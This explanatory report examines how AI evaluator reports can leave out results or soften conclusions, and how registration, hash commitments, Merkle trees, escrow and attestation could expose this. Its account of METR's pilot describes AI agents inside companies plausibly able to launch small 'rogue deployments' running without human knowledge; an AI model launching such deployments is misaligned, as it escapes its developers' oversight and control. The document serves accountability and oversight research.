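# Missing Results and Softened Conclusions in AI Evaluator Reports: What Can Be Verified

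## What an evaluator report claims, and two ways it can mislead

Companies that build the most capable AI models (developers) sometimes let outside organisations (evaluators) test those models, or review the developer's own evidence about them, and publish a report. Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for signs that a model might act against its developer's wishes. Governments, customers and the public rely on these reports because they can rarely run the tests themselves.

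A report can mislead readers even when every number in it is correct. The evaluator may leave out a test it ran or a result it obtained (omission). Or it may report the results accurately but state a milder conclusion than they support, or than its own staff believe (softening). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for stricter outside checks on AI companies, that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether anyone "softened or withheld" negative findings.

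### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In the notes to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR is unusually frank about how both could happen. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit evaluator in Berkeley, California. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results that May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

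METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

The pilot's terms allowed omissions. A company could withdraw silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn, readers of the published report would have no way of knowing. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR calls this judgement subjective and acknowledges that some interesting details behind its key claims were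 redacted without a note.

On softening, METR writes that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies. It also held back some unflattering claims, which it says it could not solidly defend and which had little bearing on its main findings.

Careful authors cut weak claims that are beside the point, and METR stands by its claims and conclusions, so this isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Readers know about the silent exit and the withheld claims only because METR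 chose to disclose them. But they can't see the withheld claims, so they can't judge whether METR was right to withhold them.

### Why evaluators depend on access

A developer keeps its unreleased model, and the logs of how staff use it, on its own servers. Without the developer's cooperation, an evaluator can test little more than the public product.

At least for METR, money is less of a concern than access, which is harder to replace. Donations fund most of METR's work, and it states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free tokens, which amount to free use of the companies' models. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators rely on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. They recommend that payment never depend on what an evaluator finds, but add that this isn't enough, because the evaluator may still suspect that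 future work or continued access depends on a favourable report.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which studies what would happen if evaluators worked inside AI companies with employee-like access, lists further pressures. Evaluators may grow close to the staff they assess or hope for a job at the company. They may also narrow their tests or soften their conclusions to avoid legal action. Developers may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect it to go well, which would bias the published record toward favorable reviews.

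The developer that grants access also negotiates what the evaluator may publish. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

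In a study published in November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This was an uncomfortable finding for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down. METR published it anyway, so dependence on access doesn't force an evaluator to reach mild conclusions. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), took METR to be implying that the case was stronger with the redacted evidence included. He may be right, but nobody outside the two organisations can check.

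Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions, in a statement that ETV Bharat printed in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up.

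### From logs to a summary sentence

A fictional case shows where omission and softening can occur. An evaluator tests a new model before release, using eight test suites, each a set of tasks on one subject. The fifth suite contains 50 cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a server. Under the evaluator's test plan, a model that solves more than half of the tasks counts as dangerously capable. The model solves 31, or 62%, but stays below the 50% danger threshold on the other seven suites.

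The report on that fifth suite has five layers, and each one rests on the layer before it.

| Layer | What it contains in the cyber suite | How a reader can be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | A record of all 50 attempts: the task, the model's commands, the outcome | The evaluator discards some runs and doesn't mention it |
| Scores | 31 of 50 solved, or 62%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 74% | The evaluator leaves out the suite, or prints the score without its interval |
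| Comparison with the threshold | 62% against 50% | The evaluator swaps in a higher threshold after seeing the score |
| Risk conclusion | What the score means for real attacks, given the model's safeguards | The evaluator expresses less concern than the scores support, or than its staff feel |
| Summary sentence | The line that officials and journalists repeat | The evaluator words it more mildly than the body of the report |

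Even the lowest layers involve choices. Suppose the evaluator finds that the model looked up a published answer for three of the 31 tasks it solved. The evaluator could exclude those three tasks, for a score of 28 of 47 (about 60%), or count them as failures, for a score of 28 of 50 (56%). Either choice is defensible if the evaluator reports it.

The interval in the scores layer matters because 50 tasks are only a sample of all the cyber tasks that the evaluator might have set. If p is the observed success rate, n the number of tasks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages, gives the two ends of the interval:

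(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.62 and n = 50, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.74. Roughly, this is the range of underlying success rates reasonably consistent with a score of 31 out of 50. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation and science department (ISED), recommends such intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the interval runs from 74% to 89%.

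In the cyber suite, the score is above the 50% threshold, but the bottom of its interval is slightly below it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would solve 31 or more tasks by luck about 6% of the time. The result therefore suggests a dangerous capability but doesn't quite establish it. Much of the trouble with evaluator reports starts with how evaluators handle that remaining doubt.

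To reach a conclusion about risk, the evaluator has to consider the scores and also judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks, whether its testers got the model to perform at its best, and how well the developer's safeguards would hold. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to give each conclusion along with the reasoning behind it and any reservations the auditor had.

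The summary sentence then compresses all of this. METR (2025) has called short descriptions of its findings "necessarily inaccurate", but it writes them because readers find them useful and because people with less context would otherwise write their own. It says it aims to give the most accurate description possible at every length, from one sentence to the full paper. A one-sentence summary has to leave out some detail, but there is no good reason for that detail to always be the worrying part. Charnock and colleagues give the example that there might be pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary report because it caused no actual harm, even though it exposed an important weakness.

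### Three misleading reports on the same test

With the same 31 solved tasks in hand, the evaluator could publish any of three misleading reports.

The evaluator could drop the cyber suite and write, "Across seven test suites, the model stayed below every danger threshold." The sentence is true, and a reader would need to know that the evaluator had run eight suites to see anything wrong with it. Registration, commitments and escrow deal with this kind of report by fixing the list of tests and preserving the files.

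Or the evaluator could report all eight suites but raise the threshold from 50% to 70%, and write, "The model solved 62% of cyber tasks, below the danger threshold of 70%." A reader who had the original test plan would notice the change, but would probably find 70% as plausible as 50% without it. Even with a threshold of 70%, "below" is too confident, because the interval reaches 74%. A model with a true success rate of 70% would solve 31 tasks or fewer about 14% of the time.

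The evaluator could also publish every result, keep the threshold at 50%, and write, "We found no conclusive evidence of dangerous capability." This wording is the hardest to challenge because it is right in a sense, since the interval extends below 50%. But the data point towards danger, so the evaluator would be even more justified in writing that it found no conclusive evidence that the model was safe. Choosing the first statement over the second makes the model seem safer than the data suggest.

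A fairer sentence would be: "The model solved 62% of cyber tasks, above our danger threshold of 50%, but with only 50 tasks we cannot rule out a true rate slightly below the threshold."

### Two meanings of softening

People who accuse an evaluator of softening a conclusion may mean that it is milder than the evidence supports, or that it is milder than the evaluator believes. Often both are true, but one can be true without the other.

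Suppose the evaluator's lead tester is sure the model is harmless and thinks the cyber tasks were too easy, though nothing in the report shows they were. If she writes "no conclusive evidence of dangerous capability," her conclusion matches her belief but is milder than the published evidence supports. Now suppose a different tester has read the logs closely, noticed that the model was one step from success on many of the 19 failed tasks, and privately thinks it is well past the threshold. If he writes the fairer sentence above, his conclusion fits the scores but understates what he believes.

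METR (2026) kept the two questions apart when it reviewed an argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR found the evidence presented inadequate. Anthropic had relied in part on a staff survey, which METR criticised for problems including its sample size and framing, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the presented evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. METR therefore considered the conclusion milder than the report's evidence could support, though no milder than its own view.

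The two meanings call for different checks. Anyone with the full results and some expertise can check whether a conclusion is milder than the evidence by comparing it with the results and the threshold. To check whether it is milder than the evaluator's belief, a reader needs some trace of that belief, such as an estimate written down before the developer saw the draft, because it can't be inferred from the scores, even if they are complete. An evaluator is also an organisation, and its staff may disagree. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some internal disagreements over how fast Anthropic was accelerating. In such a case there may be no single belief to compare the conclusion with.

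A report can omit results or soften conclusions without anyone being dishonest. An evaluator might leave out a test suite because the test environment broke and there was no time to repair it. Some material should also stay private, and ISED advises evaluators to withhold datasets with safety-critical content, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and test questions that could leak into the training data of later models. These reasons for secrecy mostly apply to a test's contents, so an evaluator can usually publish the score of 31 while keeping the 50 cyber tasks secret.

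An evaluator can soften a report's conclusions in the developer's favor without anyone lying, through choices that each look sensible. An evaluator who has worked with a developer's staff for months may give their explanations more weight than a stranger would. The evaluator may also cut an unflattering claim because its support is thin, which is good practice, but keep a flattering claim with equally thin support because nobody objected to it.

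Caution can also be the correct response to weak evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, which shows how uncertain it was in both directions. In the fictional case, an evaluator who said the cyber suite had proved the model dangerous would be overstating a result that luck produces about one time in seventeen at the threshold itself. The evaluator might needlessly delay a useful product, and fewer people might listen to its next warning. A mildly worded conclusion therefore can't be shown to be softened without comparing it with the results or with what the evaluator thought.

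## Checking that no result is missing

In the fictional case, the evaluator ran eight test suites and could have published a report on seven. A reader can catch the omission if someone recorded the list of eight before testing began, in a place the evaluator can't edit. Readers rarely have such a list. Developers publish documents called system cards with their new models. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), which proposes a protocol for planning and registering AI evaluations, found that recent system cards from some of the largest developers gave very limited information on whether the developer had also run benchmarks that it didn't report.

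### From test plan to published report

Drug trials had the same problem. Carro and colleagues note that most jurisdictions now require researchers to register a trial's methods and planned analysis before it starts. An AI evaluator could register its evaluations in the same way, in five steps.

| Step | Who does it | What a mismatch looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Register the planned tests | The evaluator writes the entry, and an independent registry dates it | The entry lists eight suites and the report covers seven |
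| Log every run | The evaluator logs its attempts, and the developer logs the sessions on its servers | The developer's log shows sessions on a day when the evaluator's log is empty |
| Commit to the logs | The evaluator publishes a fingerprint of the logs when testing ends | The logs that the evaluator later produces have a different fingerprint |
| Deposit the files | The evaluator sends the files to a third party, who checks them against the fingerprint | The deposit has no file for suite five |
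| Reconcile the report with the register | Someone whom neither company pays, such as a regulator or a rival evaluator | The entry gives a threshold of 50% and the report uses 70% |

For the cyber suite, a useful register entry would give the exact model version, the number of tasks and attempts, the 50% threshold and the rule for discarding a run. If the tasks are secret, the entry can contain a fingerprint of them instead.

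Timestamps then let a reader check the order of events. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on dated figures in Norwegian law, published its registration at 16:18:04 UTC on 16 October 2026, and its first log containing benchmark questions starts at 16:30:54. The registration also required publishing the list of models before any result. *norregel* published that list only after finishing the runs and the analysis, though still before releasing results, and disclosed the lapse as a deviation. Plans change for good reasons, and an explained mismatch is usually harmless, so the reconciler looks for unexplained ones.

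Good logs include the runs that went wrong. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a reliability study of language models, the software wrote to the log before and after every call to a model, recording the request, the raw answer, the time and the number of retries. Because of the entry before the call, a run leaves a record even if it crashes or the evaluator stops it because it is going badly. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) similarly logged a one-time marker before each of its own looks at real outcome data. Under *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, every audit that begins uses up part of a fixed allowance for statistical error, even if nobody finishes it.

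### Committing to a file without showing it

An evaluator can't always publish its logs, because they may contain working attacks. It can instead publish a commitment, a short fingerprint that later proves the logs haven't changed.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives an unrelated one. To commit to a file m, the evaluator picks a random string r, also 256 bits long, joins the two and publishes the hash:

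c = H(r || m)

The two bars mean "followed by". To open the commitment later, the evaluator reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

The commitment is binding, meaning the evaluator can't open it to a different file. To do that, the evaluator would have to find another pair, r′ and m′, with the same hash. With SHA-256, the best general method takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make. If the solved count in the log was 31 when the evaluator published c, the evaluator can't later change it to 24.

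The commitment is also hiding, which means that nobody can work out m from c. This depends on the random string r. If the evaluator committed only to the score on a suite of 50 tasks and left out r, an outsider could hash all 51 possible scores and see which one matched. With r included, the outsider would also have to guess a random 256-bit string. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a design for running AI models on private data, states that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the plaintext. With plain SHA-256, this holds only when the values are too long or too varied to guess.

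A commitment proves its date only if the evaluator publishes it somewhere the evaluator can't backdate it. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding appeal for a small open-source tool, describes one way to do this. Before a run, the user writes nine fields describing the test into a file, and an independent timestamping authority dates the file's hash. *PRML* claims only that this proves the pass mark was set before the result. It doesn't prove the result correct, and the tool has no standard way yet to link the commitment to evidence from the run.

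Deleting a single word from a document changes its hash, so a redacted document no longer matches its commitment. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, came with 15 registration documents and a table of their hashes. In the copies for anonymous review, the researchers had replaced the author line in six documents, and those six failed the check even though nobody had cheated. The other nine passed. An evaluator's log would fail in the same way if the developer redacted part of it, and a reader couldn't tell a justified redaction from a forgery. The evaluator can limit this problem by committing to each small piece of the log separately, so that the pieces without redactions still pass.

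### A Merkle tree over eight suites

A Merkle tree combines many commitments into one. The evaluator first commits to each suite's log separately:

h₁ = H(r₁ || m₁), h₂ = H(r₂ || m₂), and so on up to h₈

These eight hashes are the leaves of the tree. The evaluator then hashes them in pairs, and hashes the results in pairs again, until one hash remains:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ || h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ || h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅ || h₆), h₇₈ = H(h₇ || h₈)

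h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ || h₃₄), h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆ || h₇₈)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ || h₅₆₇₈)

The evaluator publishes only the root. Months later, a regulator asks to see the cyber log and wants proof that it is the original. The evaluator hands over m₅ and r₅ with three more hashes: h₆, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄. The regulator computes h₅ from the log and works up the tree:

H(h₅ || h₆) gives h₅₆

H(h₅₆ || h₇₈) gives h₅₆₇₈

H(h₁₂₃₄ || h₅₆₇₈) gives the root

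If the last line matches the published root, suite five's log was in the tree when the root was published. The regulator learns nothing about the contents of the other seven logs.

The proof stays short as the tree grows, because doubling the number of leaves adds one hash. The proof for a tree with a million logs needs 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do on a computer, cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events took 3 KB.

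The same paper takes as its model Certificate Transparency, the public system that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. The operator of a Certificate Transparency log signs each new root, and a consistency proof shows that the new log contains everything in the old one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log for AI assessments of grant applications, so that outsiders can detect any later deletion. An evaluator could use the same kind of log for its register.

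### Why inclusion isn't completeness

The three-hash proof shows that suite five is in the tree, but not that the tree is complete. An evaluator who wants to hide the cyber suite can leave it out before computing any hashes and build the tree from the other seven. Each of those seven will still have a valid proof. The cyber suite will have no leaf, but a reader who has never heard of it won't know to ask for one.

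Other tamper-evident logs have the same gap. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so nobody can alter or reorder the entries unnoticed. But *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy tool for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, notes that its chain check accepts an empty log or one with its end cut off. Having an outside witness sign the log helps with cut-off endings, but *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording AI decisions, points out that the witness can vouch only for the entries it received.

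One way to show that no result is missing is to fix the number of suites in advance. If the register lists eight suites by name, the tree must have eight labelled places, and the evaluator must put something in each, such as a result or a note that the test environment broke. The reconciler requests a proof for every place and treats a suite without one as a missing result.

The evaluator can also open every leaf by revealing all eight logs and their random strings. A reader can then rebuild the tree and confirm that the root covers these eight logs and nothing else. Publishing only the eight leaf hashes would let the reader confirm the count, but one leaf might contain an empty file.

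Neither method catches a ninth suite that the evaluator never registered. The reconciler needs a record that the evaluator didn't make. The developer already has one because its servers log each session the evaluator opens. Suppose each of the eight registered suites had 50 tasks and the plan allowed one attempt at each task. The evaluator's log should then show 400 sessions. If the developer's log shows 450, the extra 50 may be harmless debugging, but the evaluator has to account for them. The developer should commit to its log at the same time as the evaluator commits to its own, so that neither can adjust its figures to match the other's.

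This check doesn't work for open-weight models, which an evaluator can download and test on its own machines. For closed models, a reader would at least need to know what access the evaluator had, which reports rarely describe in much detail. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale of 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they described their context. The average was 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

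### What escrow adds

A commitment doesn't force the evaluator to open it. The evaluator may refuse, lose the file or close down, and then c is just a string of characters. With escrow, the evaluator deposits the file and its random string with a third party, who releases them under conditions that everyone agreed on beforehand. These might be a regulator's request, a serious incident involving the model, or a fixed date by which the contents will no longer be dangerous.

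The escrow agent should recompute the hash on the day of the deposit. Otherwise the evaluator could hand over the wrong file and nobody would know until someone needed the right one. If the file is encrypted, the agent can confirm that it matches the commitment but can't tell whether it holds the cyber logs or random noise. Someone with permission to read the material has to check the contents, or at least a sample.

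Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audits, in which the public gets a redacted report and the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators get the full version. Boards and executives are part of the company being tested, so only the regulator's copy protects against the company itself. Where no regulator has the power to request the full report, an escrow agent could hold it instead. Escrow could also have preserved the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study for a later authorized reader, without showing it to competitors.

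Escrow creates a security risk because an archive of working cyberattacks and unreleased model details would attract thieves, and each additional copy gives them another target. The evaluator can reduce this risk by encrypting the file and splitting the key between two agents, but if either loses its half, the file can't be decrypted.

### Proving that a run took place

These measures protect a log only after the evaluator has written it. The evaluator could still have invented the log, or the developer could have supplied a weaker model than the one it named. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 link a score to an actual run and model.

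Some methods use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its own memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a statement of exactly which software the enclave is running, which is called attestation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) loads the developer's model and the evaluator's test into an enclave, which runs the test and signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, test code and test data. The statement goes into a public log. A user can later check that the model answering their questions is the one that received that score.

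Their prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in Amazon's cloud. Amazon's enclaves ran the model on ordinary processors, so the test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and was about a hundred times slower than on a graphics chip without an enclave, which cost $0.12. The researchers compressed the model to fit it into memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. They expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the overhead to about five times.

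Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) have since used such a chip in *Double Blind Evals*, and cite an overhead of less than 5%. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Google couldn't see the prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the model. Both sides checked the chip's signed statement before uploading anything. The researchers believe this was the first such test of one organisation's proprietary model on another's closed benchmark.

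The guarantee holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud and employed many of the researchers, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers not to help Google see the prompts. That is still a much weaker assumption than trusting Google to delete them.

Other systems use mathematical proofs instead of trusted hardware. *Sable* (2026) produces a proof that a language model's output is exactly what its published weights (the numbers that make up the model) would give. For the three models in the paper, a proof is 106 to 477 MiB and takes 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. But the proofs reveal parts of the computation, so a company that used the system on a closed model would end up publishing the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker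 that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The developer commits to its secret weights and proves that they reach a claimed score on a given set of texts. Those texts have to be public, so the method wouldn't suit the 50 secret cyber tasks.

A reader should ask which model any such proof covers. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for proving that a bank's lending model is fair, calls for a separate commitment to the model's weights, but the current software doesn't have one. The paper acknowledges that a valid proof therefore confirms only that some set of weights produced the statistic. An examiner can't check whether they match the weights that the bank discloses separately.

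All these systems prove something about a reported run, but they don't show whether other runs went unreported. An evaluator and a developer could launch ten enclaves, collect ten genuine signed scores and publish only one. In the system of Trask and colleagues, whoever launches the enclave can also switch it off, and a run that stops halfway leaves no score. Attestation therefore works best alongside a register that fixes the number of runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could prove that automated evaluations ran at regular intervals during training. With a fixed schedule, a skipped test would show up as a gap.

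### Unregistered runs and vague entries

Registration can't stop an evaluator from trying the tests before registering, or a developer from testing many versions of a model and submitting only one. Before Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) discovered this and showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that choosing the best of many variants inflates a developer's ranking. They want the site to publish every submitted score permanently. Some of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

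An outsider can't easily correct for hidden attempts. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that a public auditor sees one submitted score and none of the discarded candidates. The auditor also can't see how similarly the candidates perform, which affects how much selecting among them inflates the score.

For dangerous capabilities, evaluators may be tempted to report the lowest score. Suppose the model in the fictional case has a true success rate of 62%. In a single run of 50 tasks, it has about a 6% chance of solving 25 or fewer, which would avoid the "dangerous" label. If the evaluator runs the suite ten times and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to about 44%, assuming the runs are independent.

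One answer is to register the test protocol before the model is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered its final protocol on 25 March 2026 and committed to using it on the next eligible model from any of four companies, which turned out to be Grok 4.20. An outside researcher can't secretly try out protocols on an unreleased model. An evaluator with early access could, so for pre-release tests the evaluator would have to register before getting access.

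An evaluator can also get around the register less visibly, by writing a vague entry. If the entry says only "cyber capability tests", the evaluator can report any subset of the tasks and claim to have followed the plan. Careful authors also write vague plans by accident. *norregel* had AI agents audit a draft of its registration, and the audit found an exclusion rule that existed only as a recommendation, and hypotheses that nobody could test without asking the author what they meant. Published criteria are often no clearer. According to Manifund, PRML's author read all 29 published case studies from a Singapore government testing programme, which asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the rule for passing in only three. The author has a product to promote, but has published the reasoning for each document. An entry is specific enough if a stranger could use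 it to decide whether a finished report complies.

### Spare commitments and joint silence

Making a commitment takes almost no effort, so an evaluator can make several. It could seal one plan with a threshold of 50% and another with 70%, wait for the score, and open whichever plan suits it. The opened commitment would still be genuine and correctly dated. To prevent this, the registry can give each evaluation a single numbered entry, publicly list every sealed entry, and treat any that stays sealed as a missing result. It also has to verify who is registering, or the evaluator could file the second plan under another name.

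The checks described so far work mostly because the evaluator and the developer keep separate records and have somewhat different interests. These checks are less effective if both want to hide the cyber result, because the evaluator can delete the suite from its log and the developer can delete the matching sessions. An outside witness to the logs helps only if it is honest, and *AIREP* warns that a colluding witness could sign two conflicting versions. Comparing the records of several independent witnesses would expose the conflict.

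Registering an evaluation publicly before the developer grants access would at least show that it had begun. If the report never appeared, people could ask why. Registration would also end arrangements like the one in METR's pilot, where a company could withdraw without anyone knowing. Companies that want that option therefore have a reason to refuse public registration. If the developer and evaluator never register, readers have to depend on a whistleblower or on a law that makes registration compulsory.

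### Registers that nobody checks

Clinical trials are registered, but few people read the register. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in a six-week period in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing a standard that requires trial reports to include every planned outcome and declare any changes. The researchers compared the outcomes in each published paper with those in the plan from before the trial began, using the full protocol if it was public and the registry entry if it wasn't. If the paper declared a change to an outcome, they counted that outcome as correctly reported.

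The papers correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes (the main results a trial sets out to measure) and 55% of secondary outcomes. They also included an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial that weren't in the plan and were not labeled as additions. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction.

The team wrote to the journals about all 58. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter sent to them. *JAMA*'s editors wrote that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for the people who run the registries. The *New England Journal*'s editors replied that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registration and the protocol. That comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

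COMPare didn't compare registered trials with unregistered ones, so we can't use it to estimate how much misreporting registration prevents. The team also didn't judge whether the changes made the treatments look better. But the journals had published the papers without correcting the discrepancies, and the team could find them only because the registers and protocols existed.

Registration is clearly still rare in AI evaluation. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered public documentation for 635 AI benchmarks and found a link to a registration for none of them. Their software draws mainly on existing databases, so it may have missed some registrations.

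If registers become common, software could do some of the checking, such as counting suites and comparing hashes, but people would still have to decide whether a result in the report is the one in the plan. The COMPare team learned that two of the 756 discrepancies they had recorded were errors. In both cases, the paper had reported the outcome in different words from the registration. They also found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. The people who do this work need funding and somewhere to publish what they find. The COMPare team put all their letters on their own website, including the 35 that the journals never printed.

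## Why a complete set of results does not guarantee a fair conclusion

Suppose the evaluator in the fictional case publishes the cyber score of 31 out of 50, with the interval, and writes, "We found no conclusive evidence of dangerous capability." The evaluator would still pass every check for missing results, and every hash would match.

A conclusion depends on both the results and how the evaluator interprets them. A commitment lets anyone detect a change to the results, but it doesn't limit how they are interpreted. Two evaluators with identical logs can therefore publish opposite conclusions and both pass every check.

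Registering a threshold fixes part of R. If the registered threshold is 50%, the evaluator can't claim that a score of 62% is below it. But registration doesn't determine how to interpret an interval that extends below 50%, or how much the evaluator can infer about real attacks from a score on these tasks.

An unfair conclusion may not matter if readers can interpret the full results themselves. Whether they can depends on what they lack. Economists have separate theories for a reader who lacks a fact, one who lacks the speaker's honest opinion, and one who has the facts but needs help interpreting them.

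### Why silence about a known test looks bad

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers who can prove how good their products are may end up revealing everything, even if nobody forces them to. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so every seller except the one with the worst product does better by disclosing, a process economists call unravelling.

Suppose the evaluator wants the model to look safe, and the cyber score can only be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, each equally likely. If evaluators never published scores, readers would assume the average, 50%. An evaluator with a score of 10% or 30% would therefore publish it. Readers would then know that a missing score meant 50%, 70% or 90%, which averages 70%, so an evaluator with 50% would publish too. That leaves 70% and 90%, which average 80%, so an evaluator with 70% would also publish. Readers could then infer that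 a missing score was 90%.

This works only if readers know that the test took place and the evaluator can prove the score. Suppose readers think there is an even chance that the suite never ran, perhaps because the test environment broke. Evaluators with scores of 70% and 90% can then both keep quiet, because silence has an innocent explanation, and readers who hear nothing will guess a score of about 59%.

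Registration shows that an evaluation was planned, so readers are less likely to assume that a missing score means no evaluation was run. A commitment lets a company prove what the score was. Together they create the conditions for unravelling, in which readers assume that a withheld score is bad, so companies with better scores publish them. In METR's pilot, companies could withdraw in secret, so readers could not tell that a result was missing.

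Once the evaluator has published the 31 out of 50, however, readers have the fact, and there is nothing left to unravel.

### Opinions that nobody can verify

An evaluator can commit to a log, but nobody can check whether the lead tester is as worried as she says. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied statements of this kind in 1982. Economists call them cheap talk because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can verify them. Cheap talk can still inform people, but less so as the interests of the speaker and the listener diverge.

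The standard example takes only a little arithmetic. Put the evaluator's private estimate of the danger on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose readers consider every value equally likely. Readers want to know the true estimate, while the evaluator wants them to believe a figure that is lower by b. If b = 0.1, the evaluator can credibly use at most two labels, say "low concern" and "high concern", and the line between them falls at

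1/2 + 2b = 0.7

An evaluator whose estimate is 0.7 wants readers to believe 0.6. Readers who see "low concern" will believe 0.35, the middle of the range from 0 to 0.7, and readers who see "high concern" will believe 0.85. Both beliefs are 0.25 away from 0.6, so this evaluator has no reason to prefer either label. An evaluator with a lower estimate, such as 0.62, will choose "low concern". If b, the gap between the evaluator's estimate and what it wants readers to believe, is 0.25 or more, readers learn nothing from the label.

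Readers in this example know about the bias and allow for it, so they aren't wrong on average. But they can't tell an estimate of 0.05 from one of 0.65, so they can't detect softening in the sense of a conclusion milder than the evaluator's belief. Real evaluators do risk their reputations when they make statements, which gives readers more reason to believe them. But a vague phrase like "no conclusive evidence" risks little because it is hard to prove wrong.

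### Choosing a reading after seeing the data

Both of these theories assume that everyone who sees 31 out of 50 draws the same conclusion from it. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) drops that assumption. The audience already has the data, and the persuader can't hide or change it. He can only offer an interpretation, which the paper calls a "model" and this report calls a "reading" to avoid confusion with AI models.

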